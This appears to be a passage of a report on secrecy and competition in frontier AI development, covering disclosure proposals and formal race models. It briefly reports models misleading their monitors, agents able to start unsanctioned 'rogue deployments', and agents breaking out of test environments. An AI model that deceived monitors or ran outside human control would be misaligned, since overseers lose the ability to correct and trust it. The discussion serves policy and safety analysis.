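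Having more reviewers could make flaws more likely to be found. If each member of a team of 30 has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them will notice it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If 1,000 outsiders also look, each with a 0.1% chance, the overall chance rises to about 73%. This assumes that people search independently. The benefit would be smaller if everyone ran the same tests, and might disappear if the system were good enough at hiding its flaws.

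Finally, Kokotajlo argues that if the small group succeeds and the AI does what its developers want, those developers would have unprecedented power, perhaps enough to take over the US government. Less dramatically, he says, leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up control, and could ask their AI how to avoid one. He used to think that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse their position, which directly challenges the case for choosing the right company.

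So far the companies have been less secretive than he feared. OpenAI advertised its mathematics model, and if more than two dozen insiders spoke to Axios, then more than a few dozen people knew the secret. But neither company claims to have built AGI in private, and a company that had would have stronger reasons to keep quiet. The reports of models misleading their monitors also resemble the kind of failure that worries him most.

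### What he wants companies to disclose

Kokotajlo wants chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Under his proposal, governments would back the promise with reporting rules. Once a company's models reached a set score on certain benchmarks, it would have to publish its best internal results on every capability of interest. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to all the models it was still using internally.

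The company would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and keep it up to date. Employees could criticise the safety case online without asking permission. The company would not have to release its models' weights. Kokotajlo says he is less confident in any particular set of measures than in the argument for them.

Some readers thought these measures would reveal too much. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that they would speed up other American companies by revealing promising lines of research, attracting large investments and letting rivals train on the model's answers. Kokotajlo answers this kind of objection by saying that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China will find out anyway, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project. The commenter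 doubted that American companies spy on one another as well as the Soviets did.

Another worry was that some of the 10,000 researchers might misuse the models. Others answered that a company could limit how much each researcher used a model and have people audit a small sample of the conversations. That seems to address misuse well. The effect on rivals is harder to judge, because outsiders who use the models to find flaws also learn what is possible.

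### The case for keeping some secrets

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed how openness affects the two problems Bengio separates: controlling AI and preventing its owners from abusing it. By openness he mainly meant publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible.

Bostrom's main objection to openness is that it would bring competitors closer together and take away the leader's option to pause. Suppose a company needs six months to make a finished system safe. With an eight-month lead, it can do the work and still be first. If publishing its methods has cut the lead to two months, it has to choose between making the system safe and being first. Openness would also make it harder to accept a safeguard that slows the system down, such as in Bostrom's hypothetical case of a safe AI that runs a hundred times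 slower than an unsafe one.

More competitors, possibly including an underground group, would also raise the chance that at least one is reckless. If each team near the frontier has a 10% chance of being willing to skip the safety work, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three teams and 88% with twenty.

Bostrom also gives reasons to open AI development to outsiders. A developer gets quick feedback on whether a system works, but much less on whether it is safe, so wishful thinking about safety can last longer. Outside researchers may correct that bias. They may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about making one company's product more powerful. He also agrees with OpenAI's founders that openness makes a monopoly on advanced AI less likely.

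He concludes that the answer depends on what a company is open about. Sharing safety techniques seems "unambiguously good" to him, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about goals and governance. He is less sure about capabilities. Knowing what AI can do helps society prepare and governments see when to intervene, but might also intensify the race.

A company could publish its methods while powerful AI is distant and stop later, much as Sutskever suggested for OpenAI in 2016. Bostrom accepts that this may avoid some of the danger. But early openness doesn't guarantee that a company will share the benefits, since it can stop publishing when the technology becomes valuable.

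Charnock and colleagues apply similar distinctions to models that do sensitive work inside a company. They would let developers give the public a summary and send the details confidentially to regulators or trusted auditors. The table combines their approach with Bostrom's.

| What a company might hide | Main reason to hide it | Who should be able to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone who copies them has the model | Only the company, though outsiders can test the model under supervision |
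| Training methods and code | Rivals and hidden groups could catch up | Auditors, where safety depends on them |
| Details of monitoring and security | Attackers, or the AI itself, could get around them | Regulators and auditors |
| Capabilities | Rivals might speed up | The public in outline, regulators in detail |
| Risks and accidents | Embarrassment, or clues for attackers | The public, with dangerous details removed |
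| Plans, goals and internal rules | Commercial advantage or embarrassment | The public in outline, regulators in detail |

A leading company has the strongest case for secrecy about its model weights and methods that would help someone build a weapon or a rival system. Its case for hiding risks and plans is much weaker, because an underground group would learn little about building AI from hearing that the company's model had deceived its monitors, or that human experts check only half of the changes to its training software.

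Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They want the reports to prioritise how the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public models, what safeguards are in place, what worrying behaviour the company watches for, and how much of the work on its training systems is reviewed by human experts. They would keep some figures confidential, such as the share of computing devoted to internal models, because a sudden increase could alarm rivals. They also warn that a company may investigate its own practices less thoroughly if it has to publish what it finds, which is another reason to keep reports confidential.

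### Who checks what the company reports?

A company could understate what its models can do, and a regulator that sees only the company's report might never know. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. That seems optimistic, since a company that expects its next model to win the race may care little about a later dispute.

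Letting outsiders examine the models is a better check. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such a deployment very hard to shut down, but it expected this to become easier within months.

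The companies could not veto the report, but each could remove confidential information about itself or withdraw without the public finding out. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. The exercise shows that outsiders can study internal models while the weights stay private, but a company with something serious to hide could have withdrawn.

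A more drastic remedy is to make companies release their models. Amodei has suggested a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. Millions of users would then have a chance to find its faults before those faults could affect the next model.

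Patel's rule would prevent a company from moving far ahead in private, but it would work badly for a model that is too dangerous to release. The company would have to either release the model anyway or stop using it to develop the next one. Some people would welcome the second option because it would slow AI progress, but a company under competitive pressure might release the model. If a few thousand researchers had supervised access instead, they would find fewer faults than the public would, but the risk of misuse would be lower.

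### What a secretive company still has over a hidden group

A company that doesn't tell outsiders what its best system can do still has its resources and can still be sued, though victims may struggle to show what harmed them. But much like a secret state programme, it loses the benefit of outside testing, and its employees can warn the public only by breaking confidentiality.

Secrecy can make a leading company much more dangerous, even if the company remains much safer than a hidden group. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a visible company builds powerful AI first, 25% if a secretive company does, and 50% if a hidden group does. The hidden group is then five times as dangerous as the visible company but only twice as dangerous as the secretive one. Secrecy also strengthens the case for a permanent ban. If the company is visible, a ban lowers the risk only if the hidden group's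 chance of building powerful AI under the ban is below 20%, but if the company is secretive, that threshold rises to 50%.

With the same figures, a disclosure rule that makes a secretive company visible but raises the hidden group's chance of winning from 2% to 5% would cut the overall risk from 25.5% to 12%. The rule would do more harm than good only if it raised that chance above about 39%. The figures are invented, but a group without chips or weights would not gain nearly that much from a summary of capabilities and accidents, though it might from published weights.

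If testing and reporting duties begin only when a company releases a model, the company can postpone them by keeping the model to itself. Some of the laws already described try to prevent this by covering internal use. Enforcing such duties would be far easier than searching for an underground laboratory, because the government already knows where the company's offices and data centres are and only has to send inspectors with the authority to look inside.

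## Why might competition make developers less careful?

A company that lets inspectors in may still rush if a rival is close behind. Bostrom warned that a company with a short lead can be forced to choose between making its system safe and being first. Formal models can show how that choice depends on the size of the lead, the number of rivals and what they know about one another. These models are so simplified that their exact results matter less than the assumptions behind them.

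### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed *capability*, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

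Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. The second team would then win, but its AI would work with a probability of slightly less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team values that outcome at *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

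*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level, *s*, to its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/*e*. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can choose total safety.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6, and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. The second team could still win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because its own AI would then be worth just under 0.3 to it, and the leader's AI is already worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

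The best team always wins this version of the race, but the threat from the second team still changes how safe the AI is. A leader may therefore have good reason to rush even if its rival never overtakes it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They think people can do less about how much a team gains by cutting corners, since that depends mostly on the technology.

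### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They assumed each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is small, teams differ little in skill, so a team can gain a lot by dropping its precautions.

If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same safety level. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

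*s* = µ/(*en*),

or the teams choose total safety if this comes to more than 1. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

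Development is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because then no team knows that it is weak or that a rival is close. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the leader takes risks if the second team is close. This can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as in the table when enmity is 0.5.

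Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, with an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is less likely than the best of two to be weak enough to take risks.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to their model's case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's companies publish benchmark scores with each new AI model, so they know much more about one another. In the 2013 model, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous, but that result depends heavily on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level only once and can't respond to its rivals.

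### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

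When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms would do this because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Competition can lead a firm to take a risk it would otherwise avoid, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first firm to reach AGI gains 10 if all goes well, but there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 30. A firm with no rivals would lose 2 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30), so it would not try. Now suppose an equally capable rival is going ahead anyway, and the risk is the same whether one firm competes or two. A firm that stays out loses 9 on average, because it shares in the catastrophe and cannot win the prize. A firm that competes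 has an even chance of winning, so it loses only 5.5 on average. Both firms will therefore compete, though both would be better off if neither did.

Investment theory gives a similar result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the right to delay deploying AI as an option, like the right to buy a share later. In the model, rivals deploy early even though the expected value is negative. If ruin is equally likely whoever moves first, the option to delay has no value as protection against it.

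This could explain why some company leaders build a technology they warn could be catastrophic. They may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down, yet refuse to slow down alone. But their behaviour would also fit leaders who exaggerate the danger or just want the money, so it doesn't show that the model is right.

Giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. Below a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI safer because firms spend enough of them on safety, but above that number they make it more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore reduce the danger in a race between many firms and increase it in a race between a few.

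### What would persuade a lab to wait a month?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much competition speeds up development. Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. In the main scenario, three racing labs each use 50% of their compute for capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months.

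In the model, danger is measured as a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. If the hazards over the whole period add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

When labs take longer, safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, but dangerous systems are also in use for longer. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net amount by which cumulative hazard falls when all the labs take one month longer. If safety researchers learned nothing, *V* would be negative and delay would only make a catastrophe more likely. This agrees with the earlier result that a pause does no good if nobody learns from it.

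A catastrophe at any lab would destroy them all. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3*B*. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize over that rival by about 2.5.

If three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize and expects to end up with 2*B*. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05*B*, or 2.5% of its expected total. Receiving the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, so a lab that waits a month gives up 2.75% of that total.

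If only one lab waits, however, it removes just a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, because the other two carry on. It therefore waits only if a third of *V* is at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must be about 8.3%. With *N* labs, the condition is

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, and κ is the contest's sensitivity to early arrival, 0.075. π is the prize's share of everything the labs could win. It equals 3/(3 + *N*), so it falls as labs are added.

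| Labs | π | *Nr* | κ(*N* − 1)π | *V* needed for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

If three labs working at full speed all delayed by one month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. That is a large benefit for one month, but it gives no single lab a reason to slow down further.

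The table assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given speed, so all the extra risk comes from the labs' incentives to go faster. Gan also tries adding a fixed hazard for each new lab. Labs then don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case with one to five labs.

### A common rule, one cautious lab and full publication

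If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, no lab could gain on another by hurrying, and each month of delay would remove all of *V*. Waiting would then be worthwhile for the labs as a group whenever *V* was at least 0.25%, instead of 8.3%.

| Arrangement with three labs | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
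| One lab slows to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | Differs between labs | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Immediate publication of all findings | 0.06% on average | 69 months | 6% |

Research continues even at a 0.06% share of compute, because in the model the labs' compute doubles every six months whatever they do. After 69 months they have almost 3,000 times as much, so 0.06% of it is more than all the compute they had at the start. The timetable would be different if a rule also stopped companies from buying chips.

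One lab's restraint achieves only about 27% of what the common rule would. Its rivals still race, though they slow down somewhat, from 50% to 35%, because they now face a weaker competitor. Their response also depends on the size of the prize. With three labs and a prize worth less than 3*B*, rivals would speed up slightly if one lab slowed slightly. UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors should slow down too if one company convincingly promises to be more careful.

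In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by every lab to go slowly would not last, because each lab could gain by secretly speeding up. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed. These measures could reduce the risk by making labs devote more compute to safety, but the labs would respond by racing harder. If they all raised safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%, research's share would rise from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule, with the same share for safety, the probability would be about 4%.

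Better safety methods can also lead racing labs to speed up, which cancels some of the benefit. If each month of safety research produced a quarter more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept developing AI at the same speed. Because racing labs would speed up, it would fall only to 66%.

If every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable, no lab can get ahead of its rivals by doing more research. The extra research would still bring the danger closer for everyone, including the lab that does it, so each lab chooses the same pace that the common rule would set.

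This seems to contradict Bostrom, who feared that openness would take away the leader's time for safety work. But Bostrom's competitors can still overtake one another after they publish, whereas in Gan's ideal case they can't, because nothing stays private for even a day. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, which brings back part of the race. Publication also helps foreign rivals, whom Gan's model doesn't include, and would help any hidden group that could read the papers.

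### How much depends on the assumed 75%?

Gan assumes the 75% probability of catastrophe, so the model provides no evidence for it. That figure, the 18 months and the three companies all come from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario. The 50% research share is another assumption. Gan chose the value of κ that would make labs race at exactly that speed, so the model can't show that real labs would.

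If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%, a still large reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing lab would accept a month's delay if *V* were 1.7%, which is about seven times the threshold under the common rule instead of 33 times.

The main cause of the danger also becomes less clear. Labs race partly to win the prize for speed and partly because each ignores most of the harm its speed does to the others. In the 75% case, removing the prize first would close 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first had to count the full harm of its own research, removing the prize would close only the remaining 39%. The prize's average share of the gap is 65%, and it falls to 44% in the 25% case. The prize matters a lot in both cases, but calling it the main cause requires a high estimate of the danger.

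If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three labs settle on a 50% research share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these don't assume a full-speed takeoff. The calculation also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because slowing down then exposes the labs to so much extra danger that it can stop being worthwhile.

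The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a rule for all labs is more convincing, because it depends mainly on the fact that one lab can't remove the danger its rivals create.

### When rivals hold one another back

Competition doesn't always lead to a race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. They wrote the paper after Amodei called on developers in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", and they ask when profit-seeking firms would do so without government involvement.

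Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety improves by itself at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than racing. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens. If they advance only as fast as safety, which the paper calls pacing, they face no risk.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability improves and shrink at the lower rate β as its rival's improves. When both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. When both pace, their capabilities improve at a fraction *g* of racing speed, so profits grow at *g*(α − β), which is slower by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races loses more growth, (1 − *g*)α compared with racing too, because its rival does not slow down.

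Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the *effective hazard*, the constant level of risk that would make racing exactly as costly as it is when the risk changes over time. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. In their main theorem:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
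- If it lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two level firms each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace, and about 0.345 if both race. Both would prefer to pace. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it races too. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and an agreement could move them from racing to pacing without changing the payoffs.

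Greater danger makes firms more careful in this model, because a disaster would cost them their own future profits. Faster progress in safety and more patience also make pacing easier. But pacing has to start early enough, because if safety is too far behind, the leader would rather keep racing than wait so long for it to catch up.

### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

The firms in that model can deter each other from racing because each sees when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay *L*, when the rival deploys its new system. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed at which safety improves as a fraction of racing speed. If *g* is one half, a six-month delay would allow a lead equal to three months of racing. The rival can start racing when it finds out,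 but it can't recover the time it lost.

At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example above, if the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety, the formula allows a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, it allows only about 0.09. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison is meaningful. Firms that see less danger need to watch each other much more closely. At very high levels of danger, pacing can survive any delay, and at low levels it fails even with almost no delay.

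Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion seems opposite to the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about rivals makes a disaster more likely. The conclusions differ because each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses only once, so it can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other, so a firm can also stop racing when it sees that a rival has stopped. Real companies repeatedly decide how fast to go, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide to most of the race. The older model may fit the last few weeks before a decisive system is built, when companies would have no time left to respond.

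If so, letting outside evaluators see a company's internal models would encourage restraint as well as improve safety testing. Kokotajlo guesses that three to nine months pass between a new capability and its announcement, which would leave plenty of time to build a secret lead. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that an internal model creates no risk until the firm deploys it. This is too optimistic, because agents broke out of test environments in 2026, so secrecy could do more harm than their model implies.

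### When competition makes AI safer

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), competition has the opposite effect. One company supplies a language model to several firms that compete for customers. A travel agency, for example, might use the model in a chatbot that could give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents damage the agency's reputation, and it can reduce them by paying for more safety training.

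A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. Some of its gain is their loss, which means that competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. The benefit of lower costs to a single firm exceeds its benefit to the whole industry by a factor of

(2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ),

where *m* is the number of firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five firms and a γ of 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If the extra cost of accidents halves each time the amount of safety training doubles, the firms buy about 53% more training than would be best for their joint profits.

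However, adding firms can also reduce safety, because each firm sells less as competition grows and so has less to protect. With the same figures, and as long as the firms rather than the supplier provide the last of the safety training, each firm's level of training is about 17% lower with five firms than with two. The five firms still spend more on it than is best for the industry, because the industry's best level falls even faster.

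The supplier has weaker incentives to invest in safety than its customers do. Its safety work benefits all of them, but it has to bargain with each one over the price and captures only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little. As the number of customers grows, the supplier has more reason to invest, and it may eventually invest so much that the customers stop paying for their own training.

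### Why the models disagree

The main disagreement is about who suffers when something goes wrong. In Tsoy's model, which explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, an accident harms the firm that caused it and benefits its rivals. In the race models, a catastrophe destroys careful and careless developers alike, so carelessness doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage. This difference fits Trout's argument that markets do least to prevent disasters that harm people other than a firm's customers.

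The models also differ in what is given up for safety. A travel agency spends money on safety training but doesn't lose a race by doing so. In the models of Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita, safety precautions slow developers down, and the first to finish gets most of the reward. Tsoy's main model has only one company building the AI, so it can't show how several developers would behave.

| Model | Who competes | Who bears the harm | Effect of competition |
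|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams building AI | Everyone | Usually less safety |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms building AI | Everyone | More speed, less safety |
| Gan | Labs building AI | All the labs | Faster research |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms building AI | Both firms | Racing or restraint, depending on the danger |
| Tsoy | Firms buying AI | The firm at fault | More safety than is best for industry profits |

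Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms either rush or delay deploying AI. Firms may deploy too early if the first to do so has an advantage, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait and learn from its rivals' mistakes without experimenting itself. Waiting makes sense for accidents that a rival can survive, but it offers no protection against an accident that kills everyone.

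Competition could make the same company more careful about some risks and less careful about others. Competing for customers could lead it to make its chatbot more reliable, while racing to build powerful AI first could lead it to spend less time checking whether a new system can escape control. A good record on everyday accidents is therefore weak evidence that a company is taking the precautions that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

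### Where would an underground group fit?

None of these models includes an underground group. The developers in them are visible companies or teams with much the same aims, and all of them have something to lose in a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues explicitly exclude teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, as some extremists might.

In these models, a hidden group far behind the leaders gives them little or no reason to race harder. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are known, only the gap between first and second place affects the winner's safety, so a group in fifth place makes no difference. In Gan's model, a group that arrived four years after three evenly matched labs would have less than a 1% chance of winning the prize, even if it could sell its AI as they do. A group with a thousandth of the leaders' compute might be about that far behind. With such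 a group in the race, each lab would still gain about 2.5% from a month's head start, but adding a fourth lab evenly matched with the others would make all of them race harder.

A company that cuts its safety work and blames an underground group is therefore probably responding to a visible rival. The exception is a group that is close to building powerful AI without anyone knowing. Companies that only suspected such a group existed might rush for no reason, and none of the models covers that case.

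A hidden group could matter more once the visible companies slow down. It wouldn't obey a common rule, and the companies couldn't deter it by threatening to race, because they wouldn't know when it had sped up. A slower pace would also give it more time. In the version of Gan's model with a 25% probability of catastrophe, the common rule lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 48.

Whether that would cancel the benefit depends on the group's chance of winning. The rule cuts the risk from the companies from 25% to 3.8%. Suppose the group has no chance of winning while the companies race, and its AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The rule then lowers the overall risk as long as it gives the group less than about a 46% chance of winning.

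## What has competition done to safety in practice?

If the race models are right, developers will take more risks when a rival is close or ahead. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in volunteers and in language models, and the companies' conduct since 2022 provides a less controlled test.

### Volunteers in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company racing the other's to develop a technology. Their analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 units, compared with 1 for Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, it earned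 2 units, compared with 0.6 for Safe.

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds and nobody could plan for the last one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared them. Only winners could then suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

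The rules alone give players a reason to watch each other. The table shows a player's average earnings over nine rounds if both players make the same choice every time.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5.4 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, a player does better with Unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who must stick to one option does best by choosing the same one as the rival.

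Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions: that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who took bigger risks in a separate gambling task would choose Unsafe more often. The results supported neither. The rules may help explain why the first prediction failed. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win, and it carried a risk of only 10% in the 90% group and about 7% in the 60% group.

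The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. When a participant had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. That is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 65% chance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

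Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they found these patterns after the fact and that the patterns don't establish cause. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more careful people would have been without one. In the game, a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Copying the rival was also often the profitable choice, so participants may have been calculating rather than afraid. The experiment makes it more plausible that one company's risk-taking encourages another's, but a board with lawyers, customers and months to decide could behave quite differently from someone playing nine rounds online.

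### Language models in the same race

The two researchers also worked with a team in Vietnam that gave the game to AI models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

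GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but no single factor predicted its choices well, whereas the human players' choices depended mostly on what the rival had just done. In races with three to five players, adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano normally took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt gave it a strong preference for risk, it took more risks when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

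It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven. It was right 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when working out how a round changed the race. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters could change how it played. These results are useful for simulating AI races with language models, but they provide almost no evidence about how executives behave.

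### Google before and after ChatGPT

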